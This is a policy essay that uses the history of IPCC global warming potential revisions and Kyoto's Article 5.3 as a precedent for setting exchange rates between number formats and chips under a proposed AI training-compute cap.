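# Revisions of global warming potential values under the UNFCCC as a precedent for compute exchange rates

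## Why a climate treaty and a compute cap both need exchange rates

Climate treaties use factors called global warming potentials (GWPs) to add up different greenhouse gases. A kilogram of methane warms the planet far more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so a country that emits both can't just add the two masses. It first multiplies the methane by a factor (21, under the rules that governments wrote in the 1990s) and then counts the result as if it were carbon dioxide. Climate scientists revise these factors every few years, while the targets that governments set remain in force. Limits on the computation used to train artificial intelligence would have much the same problem, because developers do their arithmetic in several number formats, on chips from several makers, and a limit needs one unit for all of it.

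Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. It is the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and states report their emissions and meet every year to negotiate under it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, first for 2008 to 2012 and later for 2013 to 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead has each state set its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews the published science and provides the GWP values in its assessment reports. The states that have joined a treaty are called its Parties, as is the European Union.

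### Adding up gases

Under Kyoto, negotiators put carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three groups of fluorinated gases into a single basket instead of setting a separate limit for each gas. Each Party is therefore free to cut wherever cutting is cheapest, but somebody has to fix how much carbon dioxide a tonne of methane is worth. *Common metrics*, the UNFCCC secretariat's summary of the subject, describes such measures as "exchange rates" between emissions of different substances.

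The GWP is the rate that governments settled on. Take one kilogram of a gas, release it all at once, and add up the warming effect it has over a chosen number of years as it gradually disappears from the air. Do the same for one kilogram of carbon dioxide and divide the first total by the second. The UNFCCC's *Information on Global Warming Potentials* (2004) sets this out as a ratio of two integrals:

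GWP(x) = ∫ aₓ · x(t) dt ÷ ∫ aᵣ · r(t) dt, with both integrals running from t = 0 to t = H

Here x(t) is the amount of gas x that remains t years after the release, and aₓ is its radiative efficiency, or how strongly each kilogram in the air traps heat. The letter r stands for the reference gas, carbon dioxide, whose GWP is therefore always 1. H is the time horizon.

A gas's GWP depends heavily on the time horizon. In the IPCC's 2001 report, methane had a GWP of 62 over 20 years, 23 over 100 years and 7 over 500 years. Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so if it decays exponentially it has done roughly four-fifths of its warming by year 20 and practically all of it by year 100. After that, the top integral stops growing, but the bottom one keeps growing because a good part of the carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere, so the ratio falls. The ratio rises for a gas that outlasts carbon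 dioxide. Sulphur hexafluoride, with a lifetime of 3,200 years, had a GWP of 15,100 over 20 years and 32,400 over 500.

Physics does not determine which of these columns to use. Governments chose the 100-year horizon, and the UNFCCC's scientific advisory body acknowledged in 2011 that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind".

Exchange rates make it easy to add up emissions of different gases. The European Community reported about 20,310 gigagrams of methane for 1990 (a gigagram, Gg, is a thousand tonnes). Multiplied by 21, the 100-year GWP then in force, that comes to about 426,500 Gg of CO2 equivalent (the mass of a gas times its GWP). The Community emitted less than one hundredth as much methane as carbon dioxide by weight, but methane made up a tenth of its total in CO2 equivalent. With the 2001 report's 20-year value instead, the same methane counts as about 1,259,000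 Gg, more than a third of the Community's carbon dioxide. With the 500-year value, it counts as about 142,000 Gg.

### Adding up arithmetic

A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes such a cap for simplicity and studies how a treaty might loosen over time, with signatories raising the cap in steps as agreed conditions are met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, drafted a more concrete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose to limit computation partly because inspectors could detect it, since frontier training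 takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations to adjust its billions of internal values. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, which no chip sustains in practice, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

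The "16-bit" in that sentence is the reason an exchange rate is needed. A number format sets how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, but it reduces the work per operation, the memory needed to hold the numbers and the traffic between chips. *MOSS* (2025), a paper on 8-bit training, gives these savings as the reason for moving down from FP32. Sixteen-bit formats became the default for large language models. Eight-bit training arrived with the H100's generation of chips, and *FP8-RL* (2026) credits the Chinese developer DeepSeek with the first successful use of it at industrial scale, for its V3 model.

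*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) then presented a method that uses Nvidia's 4-bit format and matches the accuracy of 8-bit training over trillions of words and word fragments. It is less clear whether this holds for the largest production runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares 4-bit recipes on medium-sized models and leaves the question open.

An 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one FLOP, just as a kilogram of methane and a kilogram of carbon dioxide are both kilograms, but the shared unit doesn't show what each is worth. The H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, twice its 16-bit rate, so it would reach 10²⁴ operations in 16 years instead of 32. If the 8-bit format trains a model just as well, the developer has done the same training in half the time. If it trains the model a little worse, the developer has done somewhat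 less. A treaty could count all operations equally, weight them by their bits, or weight them by what they contribute to the finished model, and each choice would set a different limit for developers. Scher and colleagues had to include a rule on this in their definition of a FLOP.

Measurement gives only limited help in setting an exchange rate between FP8 and 16-bit training. On paper, FP8 doubles the speed and halves the memory. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that, on fairly small models, FP8 cut total training time by up to 22 per cent and peak memory by up to 14 per cent, with scores typically within a point or two of the 16-bit versions. The measured speed-up is therefore at most about 1.3, compared with a nominal 2, and it is specific to that recipe and hardware.

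A cap that counts chips instead of operations still needs an exchange rate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), compares Nvidia's GB300 with the older H200. The GB300 does 5,000 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit format FP8 and 15,000 trillion in the 4-bit format FP4. The H200 does 1,979 trillion in FP8 and has no FP4 circuits. One GB300 equals about 2.5 H200s in 8-bit work, or 7.6 if each chip runs in its fastest format. IFP leaned towards the lower kind of figure, reasoning that as of December 2025 no frontier company was known to be training large models in a way that used the extra FP4 speed.

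Chips from different makers are harder to compare. Google's and Amazon's chips did not support 4-bit training when IFP wrote. The H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at that time, but 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. One H200 is thus worth about 1.32 Ascends if processing power limits the job, or 1.5 if memory bandwidth does. IFP adds that Huawei's chips do worse in practice than on paper because their software fails more often. Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI met the same difficulty in measuring inference, the running of finished models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) replaced plain operations per second with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The choice of measure had a large effect. According to Li's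 *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Some proposals already include a conversion step. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow down by shifting computing time away from research that makes models more capable, and that they regularly publish accounts of where the time went. Because a company's log might include hours on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, the company would convert them all to a single unit and disclose the ratios it used.

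### When the rate changes

These exchange rates all change over time. Each additional kilogram of carbon dioxide traps less heat as its concentration rises, so the GWP of every other gas gradually increases, and new research changes the values further. Compute exchange rates change as chips gain new formats and developers get better at using them.

A table in the UNFCCC's 2004 paper converts the same emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide from the industrialised Parties using both the IPCC's 1995 global warming potentials and its 2001 values, which raised methane from 21 to 23 and lowered nitrous oxide from 310 to 296. With the 2001 values, the 1990 total for Japan, which emits little methane, rose by less than 0.1 per cent. The total for New Zealand, whose sheep and cattle emit a lot of methane, rose by 3.2 per cent.

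Suppose New Zealand had promised to limit the growth of its emissions between 1990 and 2001. In the old values, its emissions grew by 17.9 per cent. If it recalculates both years in the new values, they grew by 17.4 per cent. But if it uses the new values only for 2001, growth rises to about 21 per cent, mostly because the two years are measured in different values. A 1990 figure recalculated in the new values is called a restated baseline. The revision raises the 2001 total by 2.8 per cent, which is the level effect. The half-point difference in growth that remains after restating the baseline is the mix effect, which arises because New Zealand's balance of gases shifted over the eleven years.

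The swings can be much larger for computing power. IFP estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 times as much newly made AI computing power as China in 2026 counting the newest chips at their 8-bit speed, or 49 times as much at their 4-bit speed. A negotiator who had agreed to a fixed ratio between the two countries would care a lot whether the official rate used 8-bit or 4-bit speed, and would care even more if the rate changed after the signing.

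Both fields need to know who gains and who loses when a conversion rate changes, and what happens to the promises states made at the old rate. The climate treaties provide some thirty years of evidence. Compute provides none yet, because no compute treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues, who proposed one, say the political will for it does not exist. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI, and Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. That month the two governments instead discussed a system of warnings, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The limits under discussion among companies don't use FLOP. Kaplan (2026), in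 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, weighed a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to set them by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training.

The analogy between greenhouse gases and compute has two weak points. Scientists who disagree about methane's GWP can narrow their disagreement with better measurements of the atmosphere, at least once they agree on a time horizon and on which indirect effects to count. The worth of a 4-bit operation depends on the chip, the model and the training recipe, all of which a developer can change on purpose, perhaps because of the rate itself. The two kinds of limit also differ in form. Kyoto set each Party's target as a percentage of its own base-year emissions, so a new GWP can change both the base-year and current figures, and the two changes can largely cancel out, as they do for New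 Zealand. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a fixed number with no base year, so a new rate would change a developer's measured compute without changing the limit, unless somebody also rewrote the ceiling.

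## How the IPCC's values changed between assessment reports

The IPCC published 100-year GWPs in eight reports between 1990 and 2021, and methane's value changed in every report after the first. The lowest value was 11, in 1992, and the highest was 36, for fossil methane in one of the two sets published in 2013. The table lists the values for methane, nitrous oxide and two fluorinated gases with much higher GWPs: HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which insulates electrical equipment.

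| IPCC report | Methane | Nitrous oxide | HFC-23 | SF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, first assessment | 21 | 290 | – | – |
| 1992, supplement (direct effects only) | 11 | 270 | – | – |
| 1994, special report | 24.5 | 320 | 12,100 | 24,900 |
| 1995, second assessment | 21 | 310 | 11,700 | 23,900 |
| 2001, third assessment | 23 | 296 | 12,000 | 22,200 |
| 2007, fourth assessment | 25 | 298 | 14,800 | 22,800 |
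| 2013, fifth, carbon-cycle feedbacks for CO2 only | 28 (fossil 30) | 265 | 12,400 | 23,500 |
| 2013, fifth, feedbacks for all gases | 34 (fossil 36) | 298 | 13,900 | 26,100 |
| 2021, sixth assessment | 27.0 (fossil 29.8) | 273 | 14,600 | 24,300 |

A dash means that the IPCC gave no value. The UNFCCC collected the figures for 1992 to 2001 in its 2004 paper. The two sets of 2013 values for methane and nitrous oxide come from the IPCC's *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing*, a chapter of that year's assessment. The 2021 values for the fluorinated gases come from the supplement to the IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*.

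Between 1995 and 2021, the IPCC's GWP value for methane rose by 29 per cent, or 42 per cent for methane from fossil sources. The value for HFC-23 rose by 25 per cent, the value for nitrous oxide fell by 12 per cent, and the value for SF6 ended up close to where it started. The values changed because the atmosphere itself changed, scientists learned more about it, and the IPCC revised its view of what a GWP should include.

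### The atmosphere changed

As carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, each extra kilogram traps less heat, because the gas already there blocks most of the heat at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs best. This shrinks the denominator of the GWP ratio, so the other gases' values rise.

Before industrialisation, when the air held 278 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, one more ppm would have added 0.0192 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. At 364 ppm, the level used for the 2001 values, it added 0.01548. The IPCC's *Direct Global Warming Potentials* (2007) gives 0.01413 at 378 ppm, 8.7 per cent below the 2001 figure. Heating rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 364 to 378 ppm should reduce the heating from an extra ppm by only about 4 per cent. The rest of the drop must come from a change in how the IPCC did the calculation.

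Methane's concentration is rising too, which weakens its effect per kilogram and offsets part of the gain in its GWP. Collins and Frame (2021), both lead authors of the 2021 chapter, calculated the net effect in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*. Updating only the concentrations, from those behind the 2013 values to those of 2019, raised methane's GWP from 28.5 to 29.5.

This kind of change is partly predictable, at least for a given path of emissions. In its 2013 chapter, the IPCC cited modelling in which the GWPs of most other gases would rise by up to about 23 per cent under its highest emissions scenario. Methane's GWP would rise by 10 to 20 per cent by 2100 under low and medium scenarios, but fall by up to 10 per cent by mid-century under the highest scenario because the air would contain much more methane.

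Governments were told very early that GWP values would change. *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993), a background note for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which negotiated the UNFCCC, reprinted a 1992 text in which the IPCC warned that better science would bring revisions and that rising carbon dioxide would increase the GWPs of all the other gases.

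### Scientists learned more

Scientists also keep revising their estimates of how strongly each gas traps heat and how long it lasts. In 2001 the IPCC cut its estimate of the heating from a kilogram of carbon dioxide by 12 per cent, according to the journal article *Rethinking methane from animal agriculture*. In a later comparison, the IPCC attributed the cut mainly to a new formula. On its own, the cut would have raised every other gas's value by about 14 per cent (1 ÷ 0.88). Methane's value rose from 21 to 23, but those of nitrous oxide and SF6 fell, so other revisions in the same report must have outweighed the effect of the cut on those two gases.

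Methane's rise from 25 to 28 between 2007 and 2013 is easier to explain. As methane breaks down, it helps to form ozone in the lower atmosphere and water vapour higher up, and both trap heat. The IPCC adds these effects as percentages of methane's direct effect. In 2007 it added 25 per cent for ozone and 15 per cent for water vapour, a multiplier of 1.40. In 2013 it doubled the ozone share on the basis of newer studies, which raised the multiplier by 18 per cent to 1.65. It also raised its estimate of methane's lifetime from 12 to 12.4 years, which adds about 3 per cent.

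The 100-year total for carbon dioxide also rose by 6 per cent, because more of it stayed in the air in the new models, and this partly offset these increases. Together, the changes give 25 × 1.18 × 1.03 ÷ 1.06, or about 28.7, close to the 28.5 that Collins and Frame give before rounding.

The same 6 per cent change lowered the values of all the other gases. That alone would have reduced HFC-23 from 14,800 to about 14,000, but the published value was 12,400. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from revised data on the gas itself, since the IPCC adopted new lifetimes for many fluorinated gases in that report. Nitrous oxide fell from 298 to 265 even though its estimated lifetime got longer. This was because the IPCC lowered its estimate of how much heat each kilogram traps and accounted for nitrous oxide slightly reducing the amount of methane in the air.

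Revising a gas's lifetime has little effect on its 100-year GWP if the gas lasts much longer than a century. The IPCC's *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021), in a version sent to governments before publication, lists SF6 with a lifetime of 3,200 years and a 100-year GWP of 25,200. The final version lists 1,000 years and 24,300. The lifetime fell by more than two thirds but the 100-year value by under 4 per cent, because at least nine tenths of the gas is still in the air after a century with either lifetime. The 500-year value fell by 15 per cent.

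### The IPCC changed what it counts

The largest change in the table, in methane's value, came mostly from whether the IPCC counted methane's indirect effects, not from new measurements. In 1990 the IPCC included those effects and gave methane a GWP of 21. In 1992 it judged its estimates of them too uncertain to use, so it published only the direct effect, which was 11, and noted that the indirect part was positive. In 1994 it added the effects on ozone and water vapour back in, and the value became 24.5. The European Community's 1990 methane emissions would have counted as 223,000 Gg of CO2 equivalent at the 1992 value and 498,000 Gg at the 1994 value.

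The IPCC's treatment of carbon-cycle feedbacks also changed between reports. When the planet warms, land and oceans typically release some carbon dioxide, which warms it further. Any gas that causes warming therefore has a small extra effect through carbon dioxide, and the IPCC has to decide whether to count it. In 1995 and 2001 it did not count this effect for any gas. In 2007 it counted the effect for carbon dioxide but not for the other gases, so only the denominator of the GWP grew. In the model that the IPCC cites, leaving the feedback out lowers carbon dioxide's 100-year total by 13 to 15 per cent. The IPCC has since acknowledged that the 2007 GWPs may be too low for the other gases for this reason.

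In 2013 the IPCC published two sets of values. The main list, *Lifetimes, Radiative Efficiencies and Metric Values* (2014), still includes climate-carbon feedbacks for carbon dioxide only. The second set includes them for every gas, which raises the value for methane by about 20 per cent and the values for long-lived gases by 10 to 12 per cent. The IPCC thought the second set was likely the better estimate, but the uncertainty in the feedback was about as large as the feedback itself.

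By 2021 the IPCC included carbon-cycle feedbacks for every gas by default, and their estimated effect had shrunk. The 2013 estimate relied on a single study that did not account for land and oceans reabsorbing the extra carbon dioxide once the warming fades. Newer models do, and in them the feedbacks add only about 6 per cent to methane's global warming potential. The two available studies differ by a factor of two, and the IPCC put the uncertainty at ±100 per cent.

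Whether some values rose or fell in 2021 depends on which earlier list they are compared with. The value for nitrous oxide rose by 3 per cent compared with the main 2013 list but fell by 8 per cent compared with the set with feedbacks for all gases. The value for SF6 rose by 3 per cent and fell by 7 per cent, respectively.

### Fossil and non-fossil methane

Methane in the air eventually turns mostly into carbon dioxide. If the methane leaked from a gas well, its carbon had been underground for millions of years, so the carbon dioxide adds to what is in the air. If it came from a cow, its carbon was in the air until grass took it up, so the carbon dioxide only returns what the grass removed.

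A kilogram of methane contains enough carbon to make 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Published estimates of the share that becomes carbon dioxide were 61 and 88 per cent, and the IPCC settled on 75, or about 2.1 kilograms. The remaining quarter does not return to the air as carbon dioxide, because soils take up some methane, and rain and other processes remove some of the intermediate compounds formed as it breaks down. For non-fossil methane, such as that from cattle, this amounts to a small net removal of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2021 value for methane is 27.9 before these adjustments, 29.8 for fossil methane with the extra carbon dioxide included, and 27.0 for non-fossil methane with the small removal included.

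The right choice depends on what else is in the accounts, and the labels are a poor guide to it. Collins and Frame show this with 1,000 tonnes of fossil carbon, of which 980 tonnes burn and 20 tonnes leak as 26.7 tonnes of methane. There are two correct ways to add it up:

- An inventory that books all 1,000 tonnes as carbon dioxide should use 27.0: 1,000 × 44/12 + 26.7 × 27.0, or about 4,388 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.
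- An inventory that books only the 980 tonnes should use 29.8: 980 × 44/12 + 26.7 × 29.8, which is also about 4,388.

The factor 44/12 converts a mass of carbon into a mass of carbon dioxide. An inventory that recorded all 1,000 tonnes and also used 29.8 would count 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide twice. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* therefore lists 27.0 for methane from burning fossil fuel and 29.8 for leaks and industrial processes. The lower value fits methane from burning, even though that methane is also fossil, because inventories usually record all the carbon in burnt fuel as carbon dioxide.

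### How uncertain the values are

The IPCC put the uncertainty of its GWPs at ±35 per cent in both 1995 and 2001. In 2013 it gave ±40 per cent for methane and about ±30 per cent for gases that last a century or more. The 2021 values are 27.0 ± 11 for non-fossil methane and 273 ± 130 for nitrous oxide. Much of this uncertainty comes from carbon dioxide. Its integrated radiative forcing over 100 years was uncertain by about 26 per cent in 2013, and because that figure is the denominator of every GWP, an error in it would shift the values for all the other gases in the same direction.

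The UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) reports that IPCC experts told the Parties in June 2023 that the uncertainty was around 40 per cent and that the changes from report to report lay within it. This is right for most of the table, but not for the direct-only value of 11, which lies outside every later range. Whether a change lies within the uncertainty also depends on which range one uses. The 1995 range of 21 ±35 per cent runs from 14 to 28, which includes the values of 2001, 2007 and the main 2013 list, but not the 34 of 2013 or the 29.8 of 2021.

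The experts' point is also little guide to how much a revision matters to a Party. Scientists could not have ruled out a new value that falls within the earlier range, but inventories use only the central value, so moving from 21 to 28 adds a third to every Party's methane emissions in CO2 equivalent. Wide ranges give some support to updating rarely, since each new value is only a slightly better estimate. But methane's value rose in three successive assessments, from 21 to 23, 25 and then 28, so the accounts of a Party that waited would have drifted steadily away from the best estimate.

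### Which changes a treaty might pass on

A treaty has some reason to treat the three kinds of change differently. If scientists correct an estimate, the old value was wrong for 1990 as well as for today, so it makes sense to restate the baseline. If the atmosphere has changed, the old value may have been right at the time, and restating 1990 emissions with 2019 values treats methane emitted in 1990 as if it had entered the 2019 atmosphere. But if each year's emissions were converted at that year's value, the total for a Party with steady methane emissions would slowly rise, largely because of carbon dioxide that other countries had emitted.

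Governments have some say in what to count. For example, the Parties to the Paris Agreement adopted the main 2013 list but left out its value for fossil methane.

Doing this in practice requires splitting each revision into its parts, which the IPCC's tables don't show. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023), in *Greenhouse gas metrics in IPCC reports*, gave the Parties a list of six causes of change, from lifetimes to carbon-cycle feedbacks, but didn't sort them in this way. Collins and Frame did break down the revision from 2013 to 2021. The table below gives the breakdown for methane. Each row includes all the changes above it, and the last column sorts the steps into the three kinds.

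| Change | Methane GWP | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 value before rounding | 28.5 | |
| Concentrations of 2019 | 29.5 | Atmosphere |
| New calculation of heating effects | 35.2 | Knowledge |
| Quick adjustments in the lower atmosphere | 30.4 | Knowledge or convention |
| New chemistry (ozone, water vapour) | 27.7 | Knowledge |
| Shorter methane lifetime | 26.4 | Knowledge |
| Carbon-cycle feedbacks for methane | 27.9 | Convention |

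The value fell by 0.6 overall, although individual steps changed it by as much as 5.7. The step sizes would differ somewhat in a different order. The matching column for nitrous oxide is less reliable, because it ends at 264 and the published value is 273.

The adjustments are hard to classify as either improved knowledge or a change in convention. They are changes in the lower atmosphere that follow soon after a gas is added, before the surface has had time to warm. Scientists now understand them better, but the IPCC also decided to start counting them for these gases. A treaty that adopted only improvements in knowledge would have changed methane's value from 28.5 to about 25.5 if the adjustments count as knowledge, or to about 29.5 if they count as convention.

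## Kyoto's first period, 2008 to 2012, with values fixed when the targets were set

During the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, Parties counted their emissions with the IPCC's 1995 global warming potentials, although the IPCC had published newer values in 2001 and 2007. The negotiators intended this and provided for it in Article 5.3 of the treaty.

### What Article 5.3 requires

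The first sentence of Article 5.3 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997) requires Parties to use the global warming potentials that the IPCC has accepted and that the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the UNFCCC's members, agreed on at its third session, in Kyoto. A value therefore needs both the IPCC's acceptance and governments' agreement. When the IPCC raised methane's value from 21 to 23 in 2001, Kyoto accounts did not change, because governments had not agreed to the new figure. Governments also could not negotiate a methane value of their own.

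The next sentence obliges the Parties to review the values regularly but to revise them only "as appropriate". They are to base this work on the IPCC's findings and advice from the UNFCCC's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), among other sources. The sentence covers each gas separately, so in principle they could change the value for methane without changing the one for nitrous oxide.

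Under the last sentence, a revised value applies only to the emission targets in Article 3, and only in a commitment period "adopted subsequent to that revision". The revision must therefore come before governments adopt the targets, not just before the period starts. Governments adopted the targets for 2008 to 2012 in December 1997, so no later revision could apply to them, even one made in 1998, ten years before the period began.

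Article 5.3 does not apply to ordinary reporting under the UNFCCC. The Conference of the Parties had already changed the values for that reporting once, according to the UNFCCC's summary of metrics. In 1995 it allowed Parties to use the IPCC's 1994 values, and in 1996 it moved them to those in the IPCC's 1995 report. Methane's value fell from 24.5 to 21, which cut every Party's methane emissions, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, by a seventh. Industrialised countries then had only a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000, so the change did not affect any country's legal obligations.

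Decision 2/CP.3 (UNFCCC, 1997) supplied the values that Article 5.3 calls for by adopting the 1995 report's 100-year figures. A Party may also report emissions using that report's other time horizons, but "for information purposes only". New Zealand, for example, could publish its methane emissions at the 20-year value but would still have to meet its target using the 100-year value of 21.

### Why the negotiators froze the values

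According to *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a paragraph-by-paragraph drafting history written under contract with the UNFCCC, the European Union and the United States both wanted to use the IPCC's GWP values. Developing countries, negotiating as the G-77 and China, generally opposed using GWPs because the science was uncertain. The United States also proposed leaving the choice of values to the first meeting of the Parties after the treaty took effect. At talks in mid-1997, some governments objected that they might then adopt targets without knowing how much those targets required of them, and suggested settling the methods at Kyoto.

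That October Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, asked SBSTA to agree on the values in advance. Its delegates thought this premature, largely because developing countries opposed it. In the same weeks negotiators added to the draft article a requirement to review the values regularly and a rule that changes would apply only to later commitment periods.

At Kyoto, on 3 December, Estrada offered three options. Parties could keep the article and adopt a decision on values immediately, let each country use its own methods, or postpone the matter to the first meeting under the treaty. Most speakers preferred to decide at Kyoto, and by then the G-77 and China had accepted a single basket of gases and with it the use of GWPs. According to Depledge, the remaining conflict was between parties' wish for certainty about the size of their commitments and their wish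 to use better methods as scientists developed them. The United States and the European Union consulted on this and returned the next day with agreed wording.

New Zealand then asked to add the word "adopted" after "commitment period". The European Union objected, but the word eventually went in. It seems to have mattered, because under a rule that protected only periods already under way, a government could have argued that the 2001 values should govern 2008 to 2012, a period still seven years off. The word "adopted" rules out that argument. New Zealand's motive can only be inferred. Methane made up the largest share of its emissions, so it had more at stake than most countries, though in 1997 it could not have known which way methane's value would move next.

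Negotiators applied the same rule to the European Union's membership, so that admitting new members would affect only commitments adopted afterwards. Depledge reports that they borrowed the wording from the text on methods and GWPs. They evidently saw the two cases as similar, since a new value for methane or a new member state could change what a target meant after governments had signed it.

The timing at Kyoto fits the argument about certainty. On 5 December the paragraph choosing the values was still in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and China was asking for a reference to uncertainty, according to the daily bulletin of the IISD (1997), a research institute that reported on the talks. The decision includes that reference, mentioning the "inherent and complicated uncertainties" of the estimates. The full wording appears in a draft of 8 December, the UNFCCC's *Methodological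 issues related to a protocol or another legal instrument* (1997).

Governments already knew how each gas would count while they were still bargaining over their percentage targets. According to the IISD's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), Estrada's text of 9 December put the United States at 5 per cent below 1990 levels and Australia at 5 per cent above, for three gases. Two days later the United States had accepted a 7 per cent cut and Australia an 8 per cent rise, for six gases.

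### From base year to assigned amount

Each Party's target in the treaty is a percentage of its emissions in a base year. The assigned amount turns that percentage into tonnes:

assigned amount = target percentage × base-year emissions in CO2 equivalent × 5

The factor of 5 accounts for the five years of the period. A Party could emit more in one year and less in another, provided that its five-year total stayed within its assigned amount. GWPs are used to calculate both the base-year emissions that determine the assigned amount and the emissions that a Party compares with it.

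The base year was 1990 for most Parties. Countries moving from central planning to a market economy could choose an earlier year or period, before their industries contracted. Hungary, for example, used the average of 1985 to 1987. Any Party could use 1995 for the fluorinated gases. A Party whose land use and forestry released more carbon than they absorbed in 1990 had to add its net emissions from clearing forests to its base-year emissions.

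New Zealand's target was 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions. The New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand Initial Report under the Kyoto Protocol* calculated the assigned amount as 61,892,996 tonnes × 1.00 × 5, or 309,464,979 tonnes. Outside experts then checked the inventory, and the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of New Zealand* (2007) records their corrections to emissions from iron and steel, cement, ammonia and road transport. These raised base-year emissions by about 20,000 tonnes and the assigned amount to 309,564,733 tonnes, or 61.9 million tonnes a year.

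The UNFCCC (2005) accounting rules fix a Party's assigned amount for the whole period once the secretariat has recorded it. The Party then issues one unit for each tonne, and it may sell these units or buy other Parties' units. At the end of the period it must give up enough units to cover everything it emitted. Other units, including credits from projects in developing countries, also stand for one tonne of CO2 equivalent at the values in decision 2/CP.3. A landfill project that kept 1,000 tonnes of methane out of the air therefore earned 21,000 credits, but would have earned 23,000 at the 2001 value.

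Kyoto's targets were written as percentages, but in practice each Party had a fixed limit in tonnes, much like a compute ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What the 2001 values would have changed

In a 2004 test, the UNFCCC secretariat converted every industrialised Party's emissions of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide with both the 1995 and the 2001 values. Switching values changed New Zealand's 1990 total the most, by 3.2 per cent. The change was 2.4 per cent for Australia, 2.0 per cent for Ukraine, 0.7 per cent for the United States and close to zero for Japan.

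The effect of the revised values on a Party's total emissions depends only on its mix of gases. The 2001 values raised methane's weight by 9.5 per cent and lowered nitrous oxide's by 4.5 per cent. In the reviewed 2007 figures, methane made up about 41.5 per cent of New Zealand's three-gas total for 1990 and nitrous oxide about 17 per cent. The change in methane's weight added 4.0 per cent to that total (0.415 × 9.5), and the change in nitrous oxide's removed 0.8 per cent (0.17 × 4.5). The net increase is 3.2 per cent, which matches the secretariat's figure.

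The effect on a target depends on two years. New Zealand's 1990 total went from 61,149 to 63,123 Gg and its 2001 total from 72,072 to 74,082 Gg, which is why restating both years changed its growth so little. The relation is a simple one:

restated ratio = old ratio × (1 + level effect in the later year) ÷ (1 + level effect in the base year)

For New Zealand this is 1.1786 × 1.0279 ÷ 1.0323, or 1.1736. If the two level effects were equal, restating the baseline would leave growth unchanged. New Zealand's mix effect of half a point arose because its carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 30 per cent between 1990 and 2001 and its methane emissions by only 6 per cent. Methane's share of the total therefore fell to about 37 per cent, and methane's higher value raised the 2001 total by a smaller percentage than the 1990 total.

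The table gives results for five Parties, calculated from the UNFCCC test. The last column shows the effect of converting the later year with the new values but leaving 1990 in the old ones.

| Party and later year | Rise in 1990 total | Change since 1990, old values | Change, both years restated | Change, later year only in new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2001 | 3.2% | +17.9% | +17.4% | +21.1% |
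| Australia, 2000 | 2.4% | +19.1% | +18.6% | +21.5% |
| Ukraine, 1998 | 2.0% | −50.5% | −50.1% | −49.1% |
| United States, 2001 | 0.7% | +12.9% | +12.7% | +13.5% |
| Japan, 2001 | under 0.1% | +6.9% | +6.9% | +7.0% |

Ukraine's mix effect has the opposite sign to New Zealand's. Its emissions halved after 1990, but its level effect grew from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent because methane made up a larger share of the remaining emissions. Restating both years slightly reduces both Ukraine's apparent cut and New Zealand's apparent growth.

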